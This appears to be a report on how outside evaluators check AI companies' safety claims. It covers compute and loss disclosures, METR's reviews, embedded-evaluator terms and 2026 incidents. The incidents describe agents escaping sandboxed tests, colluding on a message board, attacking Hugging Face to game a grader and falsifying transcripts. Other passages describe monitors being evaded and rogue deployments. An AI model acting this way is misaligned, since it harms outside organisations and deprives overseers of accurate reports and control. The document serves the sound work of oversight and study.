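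However, the error matters only if it has grown. If the outsider had also overestimated last year's compute by a factor of four, they would still have calculated the correct tenfold growth in compute, and their estimate of algorithmic progress would also be correct. Kaplan's disclosure therefore implies faster algorithmic progress only if outsiders' estimates were more accurate for Anthropic's earlier models. Anthropic could settle this by publishing the compute used for each of its models since 2023.

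Outsiders would also find it helpful to know which models were distilled, meaning trained on a stronger model's output. A distilled model benefits from the compute used to train the stronger model, but its own total doesn't include that compute. Ho and colleagues excluded distilled models for this reason. Nesov suspects that Opus 4.8 learned partly from Mythos 5. If so, its compute total is low partly because it omits Mythos 5's training, and an outsider would mistake some of the benefit of that training for a better algorithm.

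### What the companies' loss curves added

Kaplan's post also included a curve of Anthropic's pretraining loss, the measure of text prediction that OpenAI's Jakub Pachocki had proposed as a basis for limits. The curve starts with the first Claude in 2023 and ends with three unreleased models from August, September and November 2026. 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026) reports that the November model has a much lower loss than its predecessors and a clearly higher capability score than Fable 5.2, the strongest Claude on sale. Outsiders could not have learned this by testing public models, but the chart doesn't show what Anthropic's staff use the model for, or under what supervision.

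The same data show why loss can't be used to measure capability. Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet had nearly the same loss but scored 130, 133 and 140 on Anthropic's capability index. The difference in scores was larger at OpenAI, where GPT-4o and o3 had roughly equal losses but scored 127 and 149. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) attributes much of that gain to reinforcement learning. GPT-4.5 had a better loss than o3 but scored twelve points lower.

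*Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026) examines OpenAI's results for 13 models on a fixed sample of OpenAI's own code. The loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year afterwards, roughly seven times as fast. Radar Digital notes that capability scores didn't speed up nearly as much, and that researchers disagree about the reason. Outsiders saw no sign of a change this large in test scores and learned of it nine months later, when OpenAI chose to publish.

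Neither company's figures are easy to check. The two measured loss on different text, so their curves don't show which company is ahead. Anthropic's capability index is a private version of one that Epoch AI built from Ho and colleagues' method. According to *Epoch AI*, a page of notes on the Mythos Preview system card, the private version relies mostly on internal tests, so its scores aren't directly comparable with the public ones. A company could also manipulate its loss if a limit depended on it. *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal* (Larsen, Lifland and Westover, 2026) points out that one could surely build an extremely capable model that never used the letter Z. Such a model would score badly on any measure of how well it predicts ordinary text.

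### What tests of public models can't settle

Outsiders can avoid the problem of compute by measuring what models do. METR's best-known measure is the time horizon, which is how long a skilled human would need for tasks that a model has a 50% chance of completing. In November 2026 Kinniment and colleagues reported that time horizons were doubling about every 3.6 months, or growing tenfold in a year. The best public models had reached 27 hours on a new set of harder tasks with checkable answers.

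That is strong evidence of rapid progress, and METR got it without relying on any company's account of its own progress. But ordinary benchmarks can't show much further improvement once models score near the maximum. On MMLU, a general knowledge test, GPT-4.1 scored 90.2%, close to a practical ceiling of about 93%, according to Understanding AI. Time horizons have no such ceiling, but METR needs longer tasks to measure them as models improve, and has to estimate how long the longest tasks would take a person.

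Longer tasks with checkable answers also leave out much of what researchers do. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarises an article in MIT Technology Review, describes two of METR's tests of judgement. In one, models designed new AI evaluations, none of which METR's staff considered useful. In the other, models graded philosophical arguments worse than people did. Scorers can disagree on such tests, and a test that takes an expert an afternoon to grade is hard to repeat hundreds of times.

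Even a perfect measure of capability would not show why capability was rising. Ho and colleagues found that the best models began to improve almost twice as fast in April 2024. Epoch AI found a similar change in its public index and noted that it roughly coincided with the rise of reasoning models, which developers train to work through a problem before they answer. An acceleration caused by research agents might look the same to outsiders.

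Detection also takes time. In simulations, Ho and colleagues' method usually detected a doubling in the pace of progress within two or three months, during which time horizons grow by 50% to 80% at METR's rate. It also raised a false alarm in 38% of cases where the pace had not changed. The method can only start once a model is public, unless the developer runs it on internal models.

Company data are therefore most valuable for establishing the cause. METR got extensive access to Anthropic's records in the autumn of 2026 and concluded that capabilities there were advancing about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025. According to Mowshowitz, METR's range was roughly 1.3 to 3 times, and METR thought AI had probably caused most of the acceleration. But even with this access, METR wrote that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that Anthropic's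 own researchers were also quite uncertain about it.

### METR's review of the February risk report

An earlier review shows what an evaluator can do with less access. In its February 2026 risk report, Anthropic argued that there was very little risk of Claude Opus 4.6, or any weaker Claude, causing a catastrophe by automating research and development in any field. Its reason was that Opus 4.6 couldn't easily replace an entry-level researcher at Anthropic. The company treated the automation of AI research, the field it knew best, as an early warning for fields such as biology. Opus 4.6 had reached the top scores on most of Anthropic's tests of autonomy, so the company relied mainly on a survey of 16 employees.

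METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (May 2026) accepted the conclusion but not the argument for it.

| Anthropic's claim | METR's verdict | Quality of the analysis |
|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.6 is not close to fully automating research in key fields | Agrees | Significant issues |
| This is enough to consider the risk low for now | Uncertain | Significant issues |
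| The risk of catastrophe from automated research is very low | Agrees | Significant issues |
| The same would hold if every developer had similar models and practices | Agrees | Sufficient |

The survey's most important question was whether Opus 4.6 could replace an entry-level researcher within three months, given modest improvements to the tools around it. The most reassuring answer staff could choose was "Unlikely within 3 mo (<50% chance)", so sixteen people who each put the chance at 45% would have given the same answers as sixteen who each put it at 1%. A company that wants to call a risk very low needs to distinguish these cases, and METR suggested adding an option for less than 1% or letting staff enter any percentage.

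Five of the 16 participants initially chose a different answer. Anthropic contacted them and reported that they had either been thinking of another threshold or had become more pessimistic about the model on reflection. It then wrote that no participant believed Opus 4.6 met the threshold. But one of the five never answered the question directly, so the accurate result was 15 answers below 50% and one missing. METR learned this through private correspondence with Anthropic and expected the company to correct the report.

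The way Anthropic asked may also have affected the answers. It followed up only with people whose answers implied more risk, and some may have found it harder to give an alarming answer in conversation than on a form. Anthropic explained in the survey's introduction that it would use the survey to rule a higher risk level in or out, and it headed one section with a reference to capabilities "that we don't expect to see in the next 3 months". METR had no particular reason to think anyone had felt strong pressure, but it had seen only summaries of the conversations.

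METR's objection to the second claim goes beyond the survey. Even if a model can't entirely replace a junior researcher, agents might write all the code, run every experiment and analyse the results while people still chose the direction of research. That would fall short of full automation, but it could speed up progress enormously and bring the dangers Anthropic was trying to rule out.

Anthropic gave METR a private supplement with an internal review of the report, the survey questions and some results from its monitoring for signs of acceleration. It also shared capability scores, an analysis of how staff used the model, and examples of mistakes Opus 4.6 had made. METR considered this meaningful but insufficient evidence of lower risk. With only the evidence in the report, METR would probably have disagreed with the report's conclusion.

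The evidence that persuaded METR came largely from outside Anthropic. METR had tested Opus 4.6 itself, and the model had been on sale for months without any credible report of it automating a dangerous field of research. That is sound evidence about Opus 4.6, but nobody can collect it for a model that only the developer's staff can use. The review did not cover Mythos Preview, which Anthropic's staff had been using for 73 days when METR published. An evaluator judging that model in its first weeks would have had to rely far more on the company's evidence, including surveys like this one.

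METR also took some things on trust. It didn't assess whether Anthropic was right to keep the underlying evidence private. It thought AI research was probably a good early warning for other fields, but it lacked the expertise to examine this closely and asked Anthropic for an explicit argument. Anthropic could have vetoed publication of the review. It didn't, and it removed nothing, but METR wants future agreements to allow only redactions, not a veto.

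### A fourfold gain by the staff's own estimate

Self-reports became harder to interpret with Mythos Preview. Anthropic's staff estimated that the model had made them about four times as productive on average, but in its August 2026 risk report, the company said that AI had made its internal research significantly faster, though not yet twice as fast as it would otherwise be, according to Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026).

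Both statements can be true, because the steps that AI doesn't speed up limit how fast the whole project can go. If AI makes one part four times as fast, the project goes twice as fast only if that part used to take two thirds of the project's time.

The fourfold figure could also be wrong. METR is sceptical of such estimates because of its randomised trials with programmers. A commenter on Redwood Research's blog pointed out that some of the extra output may be work that wasn't worth doing before. Another suggested that outsiders draft the survey they would like the companies to use. That would remove the leading headings and coarse answers, but respondents would still be guessing.

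An experiment can compare models without relying on people's opinions of them. In a pilot that METR describes in its *Notas de investigación*, people spent up to eight hours of active time making the same training script run faster. METR randomly assigned each person either Fable 5 or the older Opus 4.6, so any systematic difference in their results would come from the model. The design measures the gain from one model to the next, not the gain over working without AI, and it covers a single task whose result is easy to check. Anthropic could run the same experiment on its own staff with models that outsiders have never seen.

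## Outside evaluators inside the companies and what they may publish

For its *Frontier Risk Report* of May 2026, the non-profit METR examined the most capable internal models at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, along with non-public information such as how staff used agents. METR's *Progress Report* (2026), a June update for supporters, summarises the evidence behind the risk report.

METR assessed the risk of AI agents deliberately causing harm inside an AI company. According to backlist's *METR’s first Frontier Risk Report*, a page that collects METR's own posts, METR looked at means, motive and opportunity: what harm agents could do, why they might try, and whether the safeguards would stop them. It wrote a private report for each company. The companies could then decide which non-public evidence METR could publish, but they had no editorial control.

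METR's main concern was a "rogue deployment", a set of agents running on their own without anyone's knowledge or permission. METR concluded that agents inside the companies plausibly had the ability and motive to start a small one. They could not have hidden a large one from a company that was actively investigating, or kept it running if the company was determined to shut it down. METR expected more robust rogue deployments to become much more plausible within months.

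### Why METR assessed companies and not single models

Most risk assessments cover one model at the time of its release. That works for some dangers, but the risk of a rogue deployment depends on the company as much as on the model. The same agent could be fairly safe at a company that monitors it closely and dangerous at one that lets it start training runs unsupervised.

Apollo Research, which tests whether models covertly work against their developers, makes a similar case in *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026). It argues that testing a model shortly before release is not enough, because many risks depend on the controls around the model.

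An evaluator can also repeat a company assessment at regular intervals, without waiting for a launch. METR thinks this is a much more promising way to assess misalignment than the usual report on a single model. It also says the pilot's breadth let it put an upper limit on the risk without the caveats its earlier projects needed. METR was describing its own work to its donors, but the claim is plausible, because an evaluator who has seen only one model can't say what the company's other models might do.

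### Capability, inclination and safeguards

METR found that agents were doing significant engineering work at the companies. They did best on tasks where progress is easy to check, such as finding security flaws or making code run faster, and could complete software projects that would take human experts days or weeks. In one benchmark, MirrorCode, an agent must recreate a complex program in a different programming language without seeing the original code. METR also set eight open-ended challenges, which ranged from hacking METR's own infrastructure to working out how to mimic sunlight.

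Agents were much weaker at strategic judgement, stealth and anticipating an opponent. The reassuring half of METR's conclusion depends heavily on these weaknesses, because agents would need all three skills to hide from an investigation. These skills are also harder to measure than coding. An evaluator can check whether a coding agent reproduced the program, but one who sees no sign of stealth has to decide whether the agent can't hide or has hidden well.

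To judge inclination, METR collected incidents and rated each on two scales. Overreach was how far an agent knowingly went beyond what the user had allowed, for example by breaking out of a restricted environment. Deceptiveness covered the steps it took to avoid detection, such as lying or erasing evidence. The incidents came from system cards, private reports from the companies, and METR's own tests, where agents had cheated in some apparently successful runs on long tasks.

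METR found that agents facing hard tasks routinely deceived people or overreached to finish the task or appear to finish it. It knew of no case outside artificial scenarios in which an agent had taken egregious action to gain long-term power. METR gave little weight to benchmarks of misaligned behaviour and to staged demonstrations, so real incidents mattered more. Outsiders know only about the incidents that companies choose to publish or that happen in outsiders' own tests.

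The findings about safeguards needed the most help from the companies. METR thought that monitoring agents' written reasoning was likely to work, because the most advanced models relied on that reasoning for hard tasks. It tested this partly by measuring how well models performed without written reasoning. The crucial evidence, though, was that the design of each company's most capable model prevented it from carrying out a long series of reasoning steps without writing them down. Outside tests can suggest this limit, but confirming it requires knowledge of the model's design.

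METR ran its own experiments on how misleading the reasoning could be, but it also had to rely on the companies' statements that they had not intentionally trained the reasoning to look legible. A model rewarded for tidy explanations might produce them whether or not they reflected how it reached its answer.

The monitoring systems had caught many instances of harmful behaviour, but their quality varied and they could fail. The METR researcher who tested Anthropic's monitors acted as a misbehaving AI model and defeated some of them with modest effort. However, the monitors did not have access to the researcher's notes and brainstorming. METR believes that with this access they would have caught the researcher almost immediately, and concluded that a current model would find it very hard to do what the researcher did.

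That conclusion depends on models continuing to write down their reasoning. If a company adopted a design that let models reason at length without writing it down, reading their reasoning would become less useful, and the monitors would lose the advantage they had over a model in METR's test. That single change could undo both reassuring findings, and outsiders might not learn of it for months. METR also did this exercise at only one of the four companies, so it relied more on what the other three told it about their monitors.

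| Conclusion | Evidence outsiders could collect | Evidence the companies held |
|---|---|---|
| Agents can complete software projects that take people days or weeks | Benchmarks, challenges and reports of real-world use | The best internal models and information on how staff use them |
| Agents often deceive or overreach on hard tasks | Published incidents and cheating in METR's own tests | Unpublished incidents and the incentives in training |
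| Reading agents' reasoning is likely to work | Tests with and without reasoning | Model designs and how the companies trained the reasoning |
| Monitors catch much misbehaviour but can fail | Very little | Descriptions of the monitors and access to test them |

### How much of the work the monitors watch

A test of a monitoring system shows how well it works on the activity it sees. Monitoring coverage is the share of a company's internal AI activity that the system watches at all. If misbehaviour is equally likely everywhere, the share of it that a company catches is

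$$\text{share caught} = \text{coverage} \times \text{catch rate}$$

Suppose a company's monitors catch 90% of the misbehaviour in the work they watch, but 40% of the company's agent activity is unmonitored. The company then catches 54% of all misbehaviour. Improving the monitors to catch 95% would raise the total only to 57%, while extending the existing monitors to all activity would raise it to 90%. If the company published only the catch rate for monitored work, outsiders could therefore praise it for spending a year on the less useful improvement.

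The missing 40% may also be the most important part, especially if it includes agents involved in training. An evaluator needs to know the coverage for each kind of activity and whether the company measures it in sessions, running time or compute. A few very long training runs might make up a tiny share of sessions but a large share of compute.

In October 2026, METR reported in *Red-Teaming OpenAI's Internal Agent Monitoring Systems* that OpenAI had not been monitoring its reinforcement learning runs when METR's testing began. Tests of a released model could not have revealed this gap. OpenAI says in *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026) that it has since extended its monitoring to every reinforcement learning run and evaluation of models at least as capable as GPT-6 Astra.

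As with other details of safeguards, there is a good case for telling the company about a gap first and the public once the company has fixed it. *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the principles OpenAI published for outside assessors in September 2026 give companies time to fix problems before the findings are published. The delay needs a deadline, though, or a company could keep a finding secret by not fixing the problem.

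### The offers to host evaluators

Brundage (2026) observed in January that AI systems got less rigorous outside scrutiny than consumer products, company accounts or food supply chains. In September the leaders of two frontier developers offered to change this. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued in an essay published on 12 September that the industry should slow the growth of AI capabilities so that work on the risks could keep up. He also offered outside evaluators permanent access to Anthropic's safety practices (Nolan, 2026). Outside evaluators who work inside a company are called embedded evaluators.

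Anthropic already published system cards and risk reports that ran to hundreds of pages. But *Dario Amodei Wants Two More Years to Understand His Models* (Ball, 2026) quotes Amodei acknowledging that "we are still the ones choosing what to include and omit". The company's control over what it reports is a better reason for embedding evaluators than a lack of documents, because a reader can check a report for mistakes but will rarely notice a missing subject.

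OpenAI chief executive Sam Altman promised evaluators there "employee-like access" the same day. Microsoft chief executive Satya Nadella also supported the idea, according to The News International's *OpenAI, Anthropic open their doors, watchdogs want full access* (2026).

Six days later a coalition of evaluation groups, including METR, published an open letter in reply. Geoffrey Hinton, who won a Nobel Prize for his work on neural networks, signed it, as did the computer scientists Stuart Russell and Arvind Narayanan. The AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026) calls on every frontier developer to host evaluators and sets five conditions:

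1. Evaluators should be independent and have full editorial control. A frontier developer should not own or govern them, have other significant business with them, or make their pay depend on what they find.
2. Each company should host several organisations with different expertise, and let them say where they disagree with each other or with the company's staff.
3. Evaluators should be able to publish their methods, findings, evidence and terms of access, and speak to the company's board without a filter. Companies may redact only for a limited time, and only to protect intellectual property, customers' information, privacy, security or public safety.
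4. Companies should not retaliate over unflattering results, and evaluators need funding that will continue if they produce some.
5. Evaluators should have the same access as the senior employees who do similar risk assessments, including private conversations with staff. Exceptions should cover only the sensitive data of customers and other third parties.

The third condition is the most demanding for the companies because it covers evidence as well as findings, but the time limit makes it easier to accept. Trade secrets lose value quickly when models improve as fast as they do now, so a company could reasonably hide a training method this year and have little reason to hide it in two years. By then the evidence would be too old to help anyone decide whether the company should have paused, but it would still help them judge whether the evaluator had been right.

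### Evidence or verdicts

In *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (2026), Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but is giving her own views, says that much of the discussion about verifying companies' safety claims is premature. She points out that the science of loss of control is young, with no settled way to measure whether a powerful system would try to undermine its operators. She adds that companies' claims are too vague to confirm or refute, and that no company's public claims cover all the important questions. Cotra wants outside investigators to form their own hypotheses about risk, find creative ways to test them, and publish as much of the evidence as possible.

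She gives three reasons to publish evidence as well as a verdict. The first is that companies learn from one another mainly through public documents, because private exchanges between competitors are legally and socially awkward. Researchers read rival companies' system cards for ideas about monitoring and alignment training, but the cards rarely contain enough detail to copy and test a method.

Private cooperation might serve the same purpose. OpenAI and Anthropic came close to an agreement to test each other's models, according to The Information's *OpenAI and Anthropic Neared Deal to Stress-Test Each Other’s AI*. Cotra replies that people have tried to share evidence privately between companies and found it very difficult. Even successful private sharing wouldn't address her second reason, that scientists outside the companies need the facts to take part in debates about safety standards.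 These scientists would suffer from a catastrophe like everyone else but gain much less than company staff from rapid progress, so they would probably weigh safety against speed differently.

Her third reason is that evidence lets people judge the evaluators. If an evaluator spends months inside a company and reports only a one-line verdict, nobody can tell whether the investigation was good. A company could then choose a friendly evaluator without anyone noticing. If evaluators have to explain what they saw and how they analysed it, weak investigations become easier to spot. Readers would still have to trust that the evaluator wasn't lying, but they could disagree with its judgement.

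METR's report on its investigation of an OpenAI security incident included an appendix on methods but not the prompts or code METR had used. Cotra still thinks a careful reader could interpret the report about as well as she could.

Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) proposes that evaluators start with a developer's specific claims about safety and try to verify or falsify them. Constantin explains that OpenAI's principles similarly define a safety claim as a specific assertion about a model that evidence can test, together with its assumptions and limits. For example, if a company claims that its training did not reward deception, an evaluator can look for counterexamples and reach a definite result.

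This makes it harder for a company to use vague language to avoid scrutiny, but an evaluator who only checks claims can miss a danger that the company has never mentioned. For example, if nobody has claimed that every training run is monitored, the evaluator has no claim to check and could miss a run that isn't. Cotra's open-ended investigations would be better at finding such gaps, while Apollo's method would be better at checking that a company had closed them. A LessWrong post, *notes on axes of variation in third party risk assessment*, suggests that generating facts and analysing evidence may take very different skills, so it isn't obvious that the same organisation should do both.

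### The dispute over publication rights

In September, Anthropic's Dario Amodei said that evaluators should be able to publish key findings "without editorial control", and OpenAI promised them "editorial independence". But both companies privately sought significant control over what evaluators could publish, according to Reuters' *Behind AI industry’s call for independent reviews* (2026), which cites two people familiar with the talks. The companies feared that evaluators could reveal trade secrets or take them to a rival.

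An embedded evaluator might learn enough to save a competitor months of work. But a person with knowledge of past dealings told Reuters that the information companies most want to protect can overlap with the information needed to judge risk. Training methods, for example, may be a company's most valuable secret, but they also determine whether it is accidentally rewarding its models for deception.

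Cotra's first argument sharpens this conflict, because she wants companies to learn from one another and each company wants to avoid teaching its rivals. The conflict is smaller for safety work than for other research. A company can explain how it investigates suspicious agents while revealing little that would help a rival train a better model. Evidence about the pace of research is much harder to share without helping rivals, as Anthropic's redactions to METR's October assessment showed.

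Two of the safeguards under discussion would have drawbacks. If companies had their own staff watch the evaluators at work, employees might be less willing to speak frankly. Companies could also bar evaluators from working at two companies at once. That seems reasonable for individual evaluators, but if companies applied it to whole organisations, METR could not repeat an assessment like the one it carried out at four companies.

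*AI labs sought control over what outside evaluators publish, Reuters says* (Stan, 2026) reports that Anthropic and OpenAI both wanted strict control until at least 5 October, but that by 8 October Anthropic's talks with some evaluators seemed to have moved on. Anthropic told Reuters that evaluators it had worked with before chose their own methods and decided what to publish. It kept the right to review and approve new evaluators' reports while they learned how its models worked. OpenAI said that it wanted only to remove secret details, not to approve whole reports, and that evaluators could say when it had made large cuts.

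Anthropic's distinction is understandable, because a new evaluator is more likely to misread a result or accidentally reveal a secret. But readers also have the most reason to want a new evaluator's report free of the company's influence, because the evaluator has no reputation. Anthropic could address both of its concerns by keeping a right to correct factual errors and redact secrets, without a right to approve the report.

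Technology could remove some of the need for trust between companies and evaluators. *Position* (2025), a paper on privacy in AI evaluation, explores cryptographic and hardware-based methods that would protect both sides' secrets. Evaluators need to keep their test questions secret because a company that knows them could train its model to pass. These methods could also reduce the risk that an evaluator leaves with a company's secrets, though they help less when the evaluator's finding is itself a secret.

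### What OpenAI's first assessors may see and publish

OpenAI announced its first embedded assessments on 16 November, with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. METR will look for misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run to date, including failures that the company's own tests and monitors may have missed. According to *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026), METR can choose its own priorities within the agreed access. Apollo is sending six people for four months to examine whether models try to subvert human control and whether their reasoning would reveal it. Transluce, a non-profit research lab, will spend six weeks reviewing OpenAI's alignment tests.

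Transluce and Apollo have published many of their terms, which makes it possible to compare them with the letter.

| Subject | The letter | Terms at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Access | The same as senior staff doing similar work | Transluce gets a handful of models and selected tests, and OpenAI decides on further requests |
| Conversations with staff | Candid and private | Apollo must involve OpenAI before substantive talks with staff whom OpenAI hasn't approved in advance |
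| Redactions | Temporary, and only for listed reasons | OpenAI may request cuts to intellectual property and other non-public information |
| Internal models | Findings and evidence are publishable | Transluce can't publish results on models that only OpenAI uses |
| Access to the board | Prompt and unfiltered | Transluce sends its full findings to a board safety committee and can take complaints to it |

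The restriction on internal models is the most serious. Transluce explains in *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* that it will have access to at least one model that OpenAI uses only internally, but can publish results only on released models. The public could learn how well OpenAI's tests work on models that anyone can already examine, while the results on the internal model go to the committee. METR's four-company pilot shows that an evaluator can publish useful findings about internal models without revealing each company's secrets.

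Apollo can't publish what it learns from conversations with OpenAI employees unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm it, Apollo can report the refusal and explain how it affects the conclusions. The rule protects OpenAI from an employee's honest mistake, but it also lets the company keep an accurate account out of the report. An employee could still help by telling Apollo where to look for evidence.

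Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, said in NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) that none of the assessors could read OpenAI's internal Slack messages. She thought only two of the four could really talk to employees, who "help you find your blind spots". OpenAI replied that there are no standards for embedded evaluations yet and that it expects these relationships to deepen. Assessors can ask to speak to more people.

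Mowshowitz welcomes the programme and its choice of partners, but concludes that it doesn't meet Altman's promise. Transluce agrees about the access, saying it isn't comparable to an employee's. It plans a fuller assessment in early 2027. Until then, perhaps the most valuable term in its agreement is the right to list what it asked for, what OpenAI refused and how the refusals affected its conclusions. Apollo has similar rights, which *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (Apollo Research, 2026) calls "meta-transparency". Such disclosures let readers see how much evidence is missing and in which areas, even if they don't see the evidence itself.

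### Who chooses and pays the evaluators

Good publication terms help little if evaluators are afraid to use them because they rely on the companies for access. Bak-Coleman (2026), in *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2*, argues that the forum's independence standard, AEF-1, does not address this problem. An evaluator could meet the standard and still soften a report in the hope of future access, or while considering a job offer from the company.

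Bak-Coleman (2026) objects in an earlier post, *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation*, that many of the forum's twelve members share funders, board members and former employers with the industry or with charities linked to effective altruism, a philanthropic movement concerned with AI risk. For example, Page Hedley, who runs one of the member organisations and signed the letter, used to advise OpenAI on policy and ethics. These connections are a reason for disclosure, but they don't establish that an evaluator has been lenient. METR has published findings that embarrassed both OpenAI and Anthropic. Few people without any such connection know enough about frontier models to evaluate them.

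Financial ties are a more direct problem. Transluce accepts no payment from OpenAI for its pilot, though OpenAI covers the cost of compute. METR also accepts access and tokens from the companies it studies. Anthropic is paying Faculty, the Accenture-owned firm it named as its first embedded evaluator, but acknowledged that the arrangement shouldn't work this way. Goodfire's work at OpenAI will be mainly for the company's own researchers, which makes its role closer to a contractor's. Mowshowitz relays a report that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire turned it down.

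An independent fund could pay evaluators without letting the companies set their budgets, but the companies would still decide which evaluators got access unless the law required audits. When evaluators publish their evidence, readers have some protection against leniency, because other experts can see when a mild verdict doesn't fit the facts. Each redaction weakens that protection, so independence is hardest to check for evaluators with the most restrictive publication terms.

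## Reports on incidents in which models entered outside systems

Some of the most detailed public evidence about unreleased models comes from incidents in which they broke into other organisations' computers. In 2026 OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Google all confirmed that this had happened during cybersecurity tests. These tests measure how well a model can attack computers, so developers switch off some of the safeguards used in public versions. The four companies disclosed very different amounts of information, and OpenAI and Anthropic later revised their first explanations.

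### OpenAI's agents and Hugging Face

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing its models on ExploitGym, a set of tasks in which an agent must use one particular flaw to attack a program and retrieve a piece of data that proves the attack worked. OpenAI intended each agent to work alone and offline, but agents found a way to leave messages for one another in a shared service for downloading software, and also used it to reach the internet. Between 11 and 13 July they broke into parts of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Most of the activity came from a research model that OpenAI never meant to release, according to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026).

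Hugging Face noticed the attack first. It shut the agents out and announced the attack on 16 July. OpenAI's monitoring detected suspicious activity in its own network on 19 July. The next day, OpenAI staff connected this activity to the attack and told Hugging Face. OpenAI told the public on 21 July.

Earlier dates in OpenAI's technical report point to a failure other than slow detection. People at OpenAI had seen the warning signs, but the people who could have acted on them didn't understand what was going on, and better alarms alone would not have fixed that. In late May, an internal team saw an agent using a message board and going online without permission. On 27 June, staff traced an alert to ExploitGym agents that were also using a message board, and advised that the test didn't need to stop. On 4 July, the agents' traffic crashed the shared service. The security team rebuilt it, which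 happened to wipe the board, but the leaders in charge of that response didn't know about the board. Testing resumed on 7 July, and by the next day agents had built a new one.

OpenAI (2026) mentioned none of these earlier events in its first announcement. It described the models as "hyperfocused on finding a solution for ExploitGym" and said they had broken into Hugging Face to get the answers.

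### What METR's investigation added

OpenAI let three outsiders, Wijk and Cotra from METR and Greenblatt from Redwood Research, spend six days at the company examining the agents' behaviour. They found that about 1,200 agents had used the message board and about 700 of them had joined the attack (*Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, 2026).

Their most important finding was that the agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how their answers would be graded. Within hours of setting up the board, the agents had worked out how ExploitGym generates its flags, so they could produce the right one without completing the task. They carried on because they believed a grader would read their transcripts, the records of their reasoning and actions, and reject any flag they had obtained the wrong way. OpenAI's grader made no such check, and the agents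 could have passed by submitting the flags they already had.

The agents attacked a company to learn how to deceive a grader, which is a problem with how OpenAI trained them. If they had only been trying to get the answers, OpenAI could have fixed the problem by hiding the answers better.

Impossible tasks made the problem worse. ExploitGym estimates that agents can't attack 30% to 40% of the target programs through the intended flaw. OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the 898 tasks, and those 198 made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the board. OpenAI is expanding the training that rewards models for recognising a broken task and stopping.

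Some agents refused to take part. Others had doubts but deferred to their peers. One agent recognised that it shouldn't harm a real company, then went ahead after another agent posted "GO" on the board. OpenAI has concluded that its models need to learn to distrust unauthorised instructions from other agents.

The agents also tried to falsify their transcripts. About 7% of the transcripts that Wijk and colleagues examined contained faked results. These all appeared to be small tests of the technique, though the investigators couldn't rule out subtler fakes. The fakes were meant to fool the grader, but they could also mislead investigators, who rely on the same transcripts to find out what happened.

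OpenAI first gave the reviewers about 285 transcripts selected for signs of the intrusion. After they noted gaps, it supplied 1,196 found with a simple search for agents that used the board. The first set alone would probably have exaggerated how readily agents joined the attack.

The agreed terms still limited both the investigation and the public report. The investigation covered seven questions, which did not include how the behaviour arose in training, how well the safeguards worked or how OpenAI responded. It covered only 26 June to 13 July, so it omitted the events of May and the later incident in which the agents broke into OpenAI's own network. OpenAI could redact any non-public information, and it allowed only thirty direct quotations from the agents' reasoning in the public report, while the private version had more than a hundred. Wijk and colleagues state that OpenAI redacted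 nothing important to their conclusions except where they noted it.

The three investigators couldn't read so much material in six days, so they relied heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the models in the attack, to analyse it. Sol made errors, and they couldn't rule out that it had lied to them. They also acknowledge that they didn't want to discourage companies from inviting investigators in future, and that this affected some of their choices in drafting and redaction. They stand by their conclusions, but investigators would feel less of this pressure if companies had to admit them.

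### What OpenAI changed

OpenAI paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release, and its largest planned run was still on hold in late August. It isn't clear how much of this was a response to the attack. OpenAI was also concerned about GPT-6 Astra's hacking abilities, and it told reporters that its new safeguards were "not a direct reaction to Hugging Face specifically", as Fortune (2026) reports. Outsiders therefore can't infer that a similar incident would lead to another pause.

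The monitors that read agents' reasoning had not been running on the tests that led to the attack. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) announced that monitoring would cover all reinforcement learning and testing in which models at least as capable as Sol use tools. The monitoring uses roughly 20% as much compute as the inference it covers. After the most serious alerts, staff must pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false. Making a pause the default directly addresses the mistake of 27 June, when staff needed a reason to stop the test.

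OpenAI says its current monitors would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents entered Hugging Face's systems. But OpenAI concluded this after studying the attack and tuning monitors to recognise that kind of behaviour. A fairer test would use misbehaviour that the monitors' designers had never seen.

OpenAI also says it was monitoring many of its frontier reinforcement learning runs before the incident. This is hard to reconcile with METR's October finding that those runs were unmonitored when its own tests of the system began, unless the two statements refer to different systems. OpenAI could clear this up by publishing its monitoring coverage for each type of work.

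Other incidents became public later, often because outsiders found them. On 4 August, OpenAI (2026) described further cases that two outside testing partners had identified. According to Willison, independent researchers reported in September that OpenAI agents had attacked RubyGems, a public library of software, in May and had exchanged thousands of messages on public wikis. The Wikimedia Foundation, which runs Wikipedia, then searched its own sites and found OpenAI's agents there too. Even an accurate company report on one incident can leave the public with little idea of how many others there were.

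### How Anthropic changed its explanation

After OpenAI's announcement, Anthropic began checking its own cybersecurity tests on 23 July. It found three incidents by the next day, began notifying the affected organisations on 27 July and disclosed the incidents publicly on 30 July. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that the company reviewed 141,006 test runs. The two affected organisations it had reached had not noticed the incidents.

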